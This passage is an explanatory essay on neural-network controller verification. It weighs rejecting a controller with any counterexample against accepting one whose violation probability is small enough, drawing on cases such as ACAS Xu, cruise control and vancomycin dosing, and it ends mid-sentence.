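# Is a neural-network controller acceptable if it violates a safety property only in a small region?

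## What it means to violate a safety property in a small region

A neural-network controller maps the measured state of a physical system to an action. In a car, the state might be the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the action might be a braking command. Researchers have trained such controllers for cruise control, drones, spacecraft docking and aircraft collision avoidance. Training uses a finite number of examples, and an engineer cannot tell from the network's weights what it will do in states between those examples. Neural network verification tools try to determine by proof whether a statement about the network's safe behaviour is true for every state in a given set.

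Sometimes a controller satisfies a safety property in nearly every state and violates it in a few. Whether anyone should use it depends partly on what "a few" means, and the phrase has more than one meaning.

### The closed loop and the violating region

The controller and the physical system act on each other. The state determines the action, the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. This arrangement is a closed loop, and in discrete time one line describes it:

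x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller, and f is a mathematical model of the physics. Any proof about the loop relies on f, so it applies to the real vehicle only as far as f is accurate.

A safety claim needs some further ingredients: an initial set X₀, which contains the states from which the system may start; a horizon T, the number of steps over which the claim should hold; and an unsafe set U, which the system must never enter. The safety property then reads: from every start in X₀, the state stays outside U at every step up to T. The violating region V collects the starts for which this fails:

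V = { x(0) in X₀ : x(t) is in U for some t ≤ T }

V is a set of starting states, not of crashes. A start can belong to V and look harmless for the first forty steps.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case used to compare verification tools. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that is following another. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, with the follower travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the leader at slightly more than 32. Then the leader brakes. The horizon is 5 seconds, divided into 50 equal steps. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or about 52 metres at the start. U contains every state in which the gap is smaller than the safe distance.

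Much of the research examines the network alone, without the physical system it controls. The property then concerns a single evaluation of the network and requires the output to meet some condition for every input in a given set. V becomes the set of inputs that produce a bad output, and there is no time horizon. Such open-loop properties are easier to check, but they don't establish whether a bad output leads to harm.

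### Why the usual answer is yes, no or unknown

A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, meaning a state in V. If it finds one, it returns SAT (the search conditions are satisfiable) and the state. If it proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines two qualities that matter in a verifier. A verifier is sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. A sound verifier can still be of little use, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

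The "unknown" answers arise because verifiers save computation by calculating a larger set that is guaranteed to contain all the outputs a network can produce, instead of the exact set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The output is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, bounds the sum and the difference separately, each between −2 and 2. It ignores their dependence on the same inputs, so it gives an output range from −4 to 4. If the safety property is that the output never exceeds 3, the network satisfies it, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this.

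Splitting the square of inputs into four quarters and repeating the calculation on each lowers the upper bound to 3 or less in every quarter, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds for a region and, if they are inconclusive, divides the region and repeats the calculation on each piece. With suitable splitting rules the method is complete, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the underlying problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative values into zero), so no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. A complete verifier with a time limit therefore sometimes returns "unknown" too.

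The scoring rules of the 2026 neural network verification competition reflect these three outcomes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct counterexample, and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The score does not depend on how much of the input set violates the property.

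Results for closed loops have the same form. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) lists 23 benchmark problems for CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. CORA proved 14 (one only after its developers had shrunk the initial set), refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. In one undecided problem, a spacecraft docks with another. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large over time to show whether the property held.

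A refuted problem from the same list shows how little we learn from knowing only that a safety property fails. In VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system, an aircraft descends towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, and the two must never come within 100 feet of each other vertically during ten one-second steps. If the pilot always accelerates at the middle of the permitted range, CORA proves safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and finds violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, only the slowest of these descents is safe. The edge of V therefore depends on the model of the pilot, which is part of f. For each unsafe descent rate, CORA supplies one verified bad run, which does not show whether the loop fails for every altitude between 129 and 133 feet or only for a small part of that range.

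Reluplex is sound in theory, but Katz and colleagues ran it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. The competition organisers face the same difficulty with counterexamples that lie almost exactly on the boundary of a property. They re-run every submitted input in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no test of validity for such borderline cases is independent of the software that runs the network.

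### From a verdict to a number

One can ask whether V is empty, how large it is, or how likely the system is to start in it.

The violation volume is the share of the initial set that V takes up, vol(V) / vol(X₀). *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity the "violation rate" and defines it as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of all inputs in the set. It treats the inputs as a fine grid so that they can be counted. Its example is a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1. At a resolution of 0.01 there are 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. A standard verifier returns SAT for this network, but it would also return SAT if only one of the 10,201 inputs violated the property. Its result therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between two imperfect networks.

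The violation probability, μ(V), is the probability that an initial state drawn from a stated distribution μ lies in V. If μ is uniform, so that all initial states are equally likely, the violation probability equals the violation volume. Otherwise the two can differ by any factor. Boetius and colleagues treat the volume question as a special case of bounding the probability that a network's output is unsafe. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that computes such probabilities for inputs that follow a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with its tails cut off. They motivate the tool by asking how probable the violation is after a SAT answer.

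An invented example keeps the arithmetic simple. A braking controller follows another vehicle, and everything about the start is fixed except the gap, which can be anything from 0 to 100 metres. The controller satisfies its safety property from every gap except those between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. Then:

- V is the interval from 90.0 to 90.1 metres, so it is not empty, and a sound and complete verifier returns SAT with some gap such as 90.04 metres.
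- The violation volume is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001.
- The violation probability is also 0.001 if all gaps are equally likely, and something else if real traffic favours some gaps over others.

The controller's behaviour at 89 or 91 metres doesn't reveal the problem at 90.04 metres. Random testing could easily miss it too, because a thousand independent, uniformly drawn starts would all fall outside V with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

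### Small is not the same as measure zero

In mathematics, a controller is safe "almost everywhere" if the starts at which it fails form a set of measure zero, such as a single point on a line or a line in a plane. A controller that failed only at a gap of exactly 90 metres would meet this definition. Its violation volume would be zero, and a gap drawn from any distribution with a density would hit the bad point with probability zero. The controller here does not meet the definition, because it fails on an interval ten centimetres long. Under uniform draws, one start in a thousand lands in that interval on average, so failures are to be expected over enough starts.

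For a large class of systems, the measure-zero case rarely arises, because the states close enough to a violating state also violate the property. Suppose that f and π are continuous and that U is open, meaning that every point of U has some room around it that is also in U. Take a start x* in V whose trajectory is inside U at step t. The state at step t results from running the loop t times, so it depends continuously on the start. There is therefore some radius r such that every start within r of x* also leads to a state in U at step t, and all of those starts that belong to X₀ are in V. If X₀ is an ordinary box of states with some extent in every direction, then V has positive volume, and μ(V) is positive for every distribution μ that gives some weight to each part of the box.

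We can calculate a value for r if the loop is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a single step never multiplies the distance between two states by more than some constant L. Boetius and colleagues assume that the network itself is Lipschitz continuous, and note that many common architectures are. If the trajectory from x* is a distance d inside U at step t, every start within d / Lᵗ of x* also violates the property. With L = 1.1, a depth of one metre and 50 steps, that guarantees a radius of about 8.5 millimetres. Continuity therefore shows that V has some volume, but gives almost no useful information about how much. The true region may be much larger than the guaranteed part, since L describes the worst case at every step. The guaranteed part can also be a minute fraction of the state space. In a system with five state variables, a box that covers 1% of the range of each has a volume of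 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth of the whole.

These conditions do not always hold. In the cruise-control problem, the property allows the gap to equal the safe distance, so U is open and the argument applies. In VerticalCAS, a separation of exactly 100 feet counts as unsafe, so U includes its boundary, and a trajectory that only touches the boundary could be an isolated failure. Isolated failures are also possible in principle for controllers that choose from a small set of actions, because their output jumps where two actions score equally, and a start that leads to an exact tie could fail alone. Away from ties, nearby states get the same action, so the argument still applies. So when a verifier finds a counterexample clearly inside the unsafe set, and no tie is involved, it makes sense to assume that a region around it also fails and to ask how big that region is.

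### The ACAS Xu networks and property P2

The standard test case for research on this question is a set of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. They explored neural networks as a possible replacement and arrived at an array of 45 small ones that together need less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used this early prototype to test Reluplex, and other researchers have since adopted it.

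Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's heading, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, and the speeds of the two. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 5 × 9 = 45 networks is used. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

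Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, of which the second, P2, matters most here. P2 requires that if the intruder is distant and significantly slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five. High scores are bad, so the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option in that situation. "Distant" means at least 55,947.691 feet away, about 17 kilometres. "Significantly slower" means that the intruder flies at no more than 60 feet per second and the aircraft at at least 1,145.

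P2 is an open-loop property, so V here is a set of network inputs, and a violation is a strange ranking of advisories rather than a collision. P2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved it for one network and found counterexamples in the other 35. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that had just advised a turn may keep advising one although the intruder is far away.

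Katz and colleagues treated a violation of Property 8 differently. The property requires one network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it. They did not measure the size of V in either case. Later tools measured it for P2, and the results differ between networks.

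There are three main views of what to do with a controller whose V is small but has positive volume. The first is to reject it, because a safety property is a statement about every state and a known counterexample makes it false. The second is to accept it if its violation probability, under a defensible distribution of initial states, is below a limit fixed in advance. The third, intermediate view is that engineers should first deal with V by retraining the network or adding a guard (a runtime monitor that detects entry into the known bad region and hands control to a simpler backup), and only then judge the risk that remains.

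## The case that one violating region is enough to reject a controller

Some people would reject a controller because a safety property is a universal claim, which one counterexample refutes. They can accept that the violating region V can be measured, but they think its size doesn't affect whether the property holds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the usual motive for this view, which is that errors are "intolerable" in avionics, vehicle control and medical diagnosis.

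The stronger reasons to reject a controller concern the kind of failure that V represents, because a false universal claim doesn't by itself justify keeping the controller off the road.

### A failure that every copy shares

A neural-network controller is a fixed function that computes the same action whenever it receives the same state, so if it chooses a bad action at a gap of 90.04 metres, it does so every time. A backup computer running the same network makes the same mistake at the same moment, and every other car with that network makes it in the same state. By contrast, a worn brake hose fails at an unpredictable moment, and a second, independent brake circuit will probably still work. Aviation standards also distinguish design errors from random breakdowns.

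If the braking controller that fails at gaps between 90.0 and 90.1 metres is installed in 10,000 cars, and each car faces one start a day with all gaps equally likely, we should expect 10 violations a day. The average would be the same if each car failed independently and at random once in a thousand starts, but a shared defect raises the risk of many failures together. If a new speed limit makes 90-metre gaps common, failures become more common across the whole fleet at once. An opponent who learns where V is can also steer cars into it.

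A small violation may also be a sign of wider failures. A network that had learned to brake whenever the gap becomes too short would not fail in a strip ten centimetres wide. The strip suggests that it learned something else, which agrees with the rule in most places. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, NeurIPS 2024). After 1.4 million training steps it flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures needed particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's uniformly random wind almost never produced. This is good evidence that a clean test record can hide a large V, but weaker evidence that a small V points to a larger one, because the study did not start from a small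 known violation.

### From a model of the physics to a condition on the network

The remaining argument is about how proofs combine. Most closed-loop verifiers compute the states a system can reach within a few seconds, and their approximation errors grow with each step, so they cannot cover a journey of unknown length. Teuber and colleagues avoid the time limit by using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that interact with continuous physical motion. Their running example is a car following another that travels at constant speed. The gap between the cars is p, and their relative velocity is v, which is negative when the gap is closing. The controller acts at least once every T seconds and can brake with deceleration B.

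They begin with a control envelope, a description of all the actions that the proof will permit. Full braking is always permitted. Holding the relative speed constant is permitted only if

2B(p + Tv) > v²

which means that the gap left after T seconds still exceeds the stopping distance, v²/2B. A longer condition of the same kind covers other accelerations.

Next comes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that any controller that stays within the envelope never collides. It depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every round of control and motion:

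p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

The invariant holds when an emergency stop would still prevent a crash. If it holds now and the controller picks a permitted action, it also holds at the next decision. By induction, it holds for as long as the controller keeps picking permitted actions, with no time limit.

Only the last step involves the network. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the actions permitted there. If the network's output satisfies this formula for every state that satisfies the invariant, the proof also applies to the network. The condition involves a single evaluation of the network, as the open-loop properties of ACAS Xu do, but unlike them it implies that the closed loop is safe.

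Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and B to 100. At a gap of 5 and a relative speed of −25, the stopping distance is 625/200, or 3.125, so the invariant holds. But the controller has to brake immediately, because holding its speed for 0.1 seconds would shrink the gap to 2.5, less than the stopping distance, and make a crash unavoidable. One of their trained networks chose the wrong action near this state, and the simulated car crashed.

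The condition is hard to check because it contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, encloses each curved boundary between straight-line bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. This approximation produces some false counterexamples. But each counterexample lies in a region where a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula, and an exact solver can decide whether that region contains a real violation. Mosaic can therefore list all the violating regions, whereas an ordinary verifier stops at the first.

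An inductive safety proof fails if the controller violates the property in even one small region of states. Forbidding starts inside that region doesn't fix the proof, because a trajectory that begins elsewhere can enter the region later. Once the network has taken a forbidden action, the state may leave the invariant, and the proof no longer covers what follows. Verifying 99.9% of states therefore doesn't guarantee that 99.9% of trajectories are safe.

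Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the proof in the same way for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. They require that the current blood concentration plus the peak added by the new dose never exceed a toxic threshold. They then use induction over the doses to cover treatment of any length. They concede that a bug in the solver could invalidate the result, because the theorem prover accepts the solver's answer without a checkable certificate.

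### Two networks proved safe and six refuted

Teuber and colleagues ran their main test on a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a different network after each advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a near mid-air collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Violating regions |
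|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe for unlimited time | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe for unlimited time | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

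In one of the violations, the system tells the pilot to climb and then orders a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and the near-collision follows six seconds later. The counts don't measure the size of V, because a region can be tiny.

The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks too when they let the intruder climb or descend. Two safe networks are not enough to make the system safe, because the next advisory can switch the system to one of the other six networks.

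Incomplete coverage can also make an unsafe network look safe. On the cruise-control problem, about 3% of one network's inputs produced unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues then used NNV, an established closed-loop verifier, to try to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV cannot handle the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to discard states close to it, where a wrong action is most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the unsafe network for gaps between 2 and 3.

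### A rare collision in the ACAS Xu prototype

Property P2 concerns only how the ACAS Xu networks rank their advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft can collide. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They defined a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

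Bak and Tran worked backwards from this set. They divided it into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the cell. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range and is where encounters begin. They rounded each state to a grid before the network received it, which kept the number of cases finite. They could then check the networks by running them on grid points, without analyzing their layers. Finally, they replayed any unsafe path on the original networks without rounding.

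The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays on the original networks also ended in collisions. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but that is already too late. In a tail chase, which is harder to excuse, the aircraft has moved clear of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into that path. In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause. If they are right, the violation comes from a flaw in how the network receives angles, which may also affect other encounters where the angle makes the same jump.

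Such failures are rare under random testing. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with uniformly random starts. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. The simulations also missed some kinds of failure entirely. In the same-altitude runs, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second.

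An earlier simulation study that included sensing and control errors estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. It could not separate the effect of those errors from faults in the system. Bak and Tran removed the errors and the collisions remained. This result is the strongest support in this literature for treating V as a design fault.

They also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the aircraft equipped with the system flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not apply to the original networks, but it shows that a strict engineer could certify a modified controller for a smaller set of states instead of rejecting the system outright.

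### What the objections leave standing

Verifiers that over-approximate can also fail to verify safe controllers. Teuber and colleagues tested four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the cruise-control states that their own method covered. One tool proved safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three returned "unknown". The team's own straight-line bounds produced false counterexamples for the "do not climb" network, and only the exact check showed that it was safe. A rule that rejects every controller without a proof would have rejected this network. A narrower rule avoids this problem by rejecting a controller only when someone has replayed a counterexample on the actual network.

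Sensor noise is a more serious problem for the strict view. Suppose that a distance sensor's error follows a Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum error. There is then always some chance that the sensor reports 90 metres when the true gap is 5, so any controller that relies on the sensor and would not brake at 90 metres has a violation probability above zero. Requiring zero probability would rule out all such controllers. Defenders of the strict view can instead require a property with limits, such as safety under every disturbance up to a stated size. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for highway driving. The other car may brake or accelerate in any way that its physical limits allow, and the proof excludes starting states from which a crash is already unavoidable. But someone has to choose the limits, and the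 usual reason for leaving out a disturbance is that it is very improbable. Defenders of the strict view therefore use probability to choose which cases to cover, but reject it as a reason to excuse violations in those cases. They are still right that, in each of those violations, a safe action existed and the controller did not take it.

The work on highway driving also shows how much a proof depends on its model. In the simulator that came with the problem, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. Prebet and colleagues had proved their safety conditions for the written specification, in which braking always slows a moving car, so the guarantee did not apply to the simulator. A controller whose V is empty in the model can still be more dangerous in use than one with a small V in a more accurate model.

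Rejecting a controller also means relying on an alternative, which can also cause harm. Sirman and colleagues cite a study that reported kidney damage in 31.7% of patients given vancomycin in clinical practice. If a network with a small V harmed far fewer patients, waiting for a perfect one would leave more people injured. Their network doesn't show whether this would happen, because they trained it on synthetic data and did not evaluate its dosing. The property they proved covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

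The comparison is closer in aviation. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier research had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe too. If both options have counterexamples, rejecting any controller with a counterexample rules out both, so it can't be used to choose between them. The argument that a network's error recurs wherever it is installed is stronger in the hospital, where doctors make different errors. It isn't a reason to prefer a lookup table to a network, because copies of a table are also identical.

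Designers can reject a network that violates a safety property and still use neural control. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) divide the state space into cells and the possible control laws into groups, then calculate, for each cell, which groups keep the system away from obstacles. During training, they adjust the weights so that the network always stays within a safe group. This makes the set of initial states smaller, because it excludes cells that have no safe group.

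Teuber and colleagues instead retrained their unsafe cruise-control network, starting some of the training runs inside the violating regions. After two rounds they could prove it safe everywhere except where the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1. This weakens the argument from symptoms, because a tool that lists every violating region can show that the neighbouring states are safe. It doesn't affect the argument about combining proofs, because even this small region breaks the induction unless another controller takes over there. Teuber and colleagues propose an emergency brake for that role.

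## The case for accepting a small enough probability of violation

People who would accept a controller with a small violating region V agree that one counterexample disproves the claim that the controller always satisfies the safety property, but they don't think this should decide whether anyone uses the controller. A passenger cares how often the car enters V, how often that ends in an accident, and whether another controller would be safer.

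### What a bare verdict leaves out

Most closed-loop verifiers determine whether a system can reach an unsafe state at all. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues object that this kind of analysis marks the whole system as unsafe "even if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low". They are concerned with systems whose motion is partly random, where a long enough run of bad luck can make almost any controller fail. A yes-or-no analysis of such a system therefore tends to give the same result for good and bad controllers. Katz and her colleagues instead use a Markov model of the motion to compute an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

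Marzari and colleagues write that choosing between two imperfect networks is "impossible with a SAT or UNSAT type verifier". In one of their experiments, two networks of the same size violated the same property. With at least 99% confidence, the first violated it on 8.4% to 13.2% of inputs, and the second on 91.7% to 96.2%.

Even the better of these networks fails far too often to use, so the experiment shows only that engineers can rank controllers by their violation rates. But for several of the ACAS Xu networks, the intervals that Marzari and colleagues computed for property P2 overlap, so an engineer could not tell from them which network violates it least.

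### Failure rates in the rest of engineering

Engineers already accept brakes, engines and bridges that occasionally fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate has since fallen below 0.4% per decade. The paper attributes this fall to a better theoretical understanding of civil engineering, which suggests that many early collapses came from design errors rather than bad luck. People still drive over bridges even though the modern rate isn't zero.

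People who cross a bridge accept the risk of both random breakdowns and design errors. This weakens the argument that design errors are too different to tolerate even at a low rate. But a bridge's failure rate covers faults that nobody has found, whereas the engineer already has an example of the controller's fault from the verifier. Leaving a known fault in place needs a justification, for example that the available repairs would make the controller worse elsewhere.

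Safety engineers combine failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures together cause an accident. If two components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. A network's violation probability can go into the same calculation as the failure rate of a brake hose. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't help, because both copies fail in the same states. Multiplying the probabilities requires a backup whose failures are independent of the network's. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that object detection with different kinds of sensor, such as radar and cameras, could meet this condition.

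### Expected harm and the alternative

In its simplest form, the rule for deciding is:

expected harm = violation probability × probability of harm given a violation × severity of the harm

The engineer calculates the expected harm from the network and compares it with the expected harm from whatever people would use instead. Both totals have to include harms unrelated to V, because a controller can satisfy its safety property and still hurt people.

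Network A is the braking controller that fails at gaps between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. A second network, B, fails only between 10.00 and 10.02 metres. The existing controller never violates the property, but it brakes so abruptly that cars behind sometimes hit the car. The example assumes that all gaps from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely and that neither network causes any other harm. The remaining figures are invented.

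| Controller | Violation probability | Collisions per violation | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries per million starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network B | 0.0002 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Existing controller | 0 | – | – | 1 (from abrupt braking) |

A's violating region is five times as large as B's, yet A injures a quarter as many people. The car usually has time to correct a wrong action at 90 metres but often doesn't at 10 metres. Choosing the network with the smaller V would mean using B, the most dangerous of the three controllers, and requiring an empty V would mean keeping the existing controller, which injures twice as many people as A.

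The rule also gives a meaning to "small enough". A network is better than the alternative if its violation probability is below

expected harm of the alternative / (probability of harm given a violation × severity)

This limit is 0.002 for A and 0.0001 for B, so a single limit on violation probability for all controllers would be too strict for some regions or too lax for others.

The weak point of this argument is the probability that a violation causes harm. If one in 500 of A's violations led to a collision, rather than one in 1,000, A would be no safer than the existing controller. Tools that measure V estimate only the first factor in the product. The other factors have to come from accident records, simulation or judgement, and a twofold error in any of them changes the result as much as a twofold error in the violation probability.

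A bad network can look good beside a worse controller, so defenders of this view usually want a limit on the probability of violation, set in advance, as well as a comparison. But rejecting a network solely because a verifier found a violation ignores the injuries that the existing controller continues to cause.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a system, since testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

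- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues call for can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't. They also allow a weaker form, an estimate that converges on a valid bound with more computation. They want the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation. A controller with a small V could qualify if its violation probability met those criteria.

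They also show how doubt about the model turns a proof into a probability. Suppose that a verifier has proved a controller safe for n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the real system stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and the 50 steps of the cruise-control benchmark, this comes to 99.5%. So even a controller whose V is empty in the model has a risk of up to 0.5% in reality, and someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The guarantee also weakens quickly with time. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and the same ε then guarantees safety with a probability of less than 3%. The proof would be nearly useless for a journey of that length, although the car probably wouldn't crash, because an error in the model need not cause an accident.

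Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will apply to a simplified and uncertain model of the world, and at best over short periods. He would find the programme more reasonable if its advocates claimed only to estimate failure rates roughly, but he understands them to be promising zero failures. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, replied that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate and that a specification may include probabilities of harm.

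In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that using a world model only replaces this difficulty with another, because the developer must then convince everyone that the world model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

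His objection about size doesn't apply to networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. The objection about the world model does apply to small controllers, as the mismatched "brake" command in the highway-driving simulator showed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Similarly, a model of traffic can include every level of braking that the front car's tyres allow, and a proof that covers all of them also covers whatever the real driver does. The resulting bound is looser, and may be too high to be useful. The paper also concedes that the approach is better suited to systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, than to those that depend on what individual people do. A braking controller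 falls between the two, because the physics of braking is well known but the behaviour of other drivers is not.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It set out to deploy AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and has since changed course twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

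ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. It cited the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that anyone tried and failed to bound the risk of a physical controller. Nora Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), still lists car electronics, medical devices and aircraft flight among possible later uses, and leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends. But the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical controllers than ARIA first intended.

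One example Ammann gives of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing is an awkward baseline for a moving car, which may crash if nobody controls it. The existing controller is a better baseline because people would use it instead of the new one.

### Who bears the risk

The main moral objection to the expected-harm rule is that it adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Some people may encounter the violating states every day, while most never do.

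Suppose 10,000 drivers use network A and each makes 1,000 starts a year. With a violation probability of 0.001, A violates the property 10,000 times a year, seriously injuring five people. The existing controller would seriously injure ten. If every driver faced the same gaps, switching to A would cut each driver's yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the change would be hard to object to.

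Suppose that traffic signals on one slip road release cars at intervals that often produce a gap of just over 90 metres. Twenty drivers use that road, half of their starts fall in V, and no other driver's starts do. The violation probability for the whole fleet is still 0.001, and the network still violates the property 10,000 times and injures five people a year, but all five are among those twenty drivers. Each of them can expect a serious injury about once in four years, a risk 250 times as high as with the existing controller.

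If all n drivers make the same number of starts, the fleet's violation probability is the average of their individual ones:

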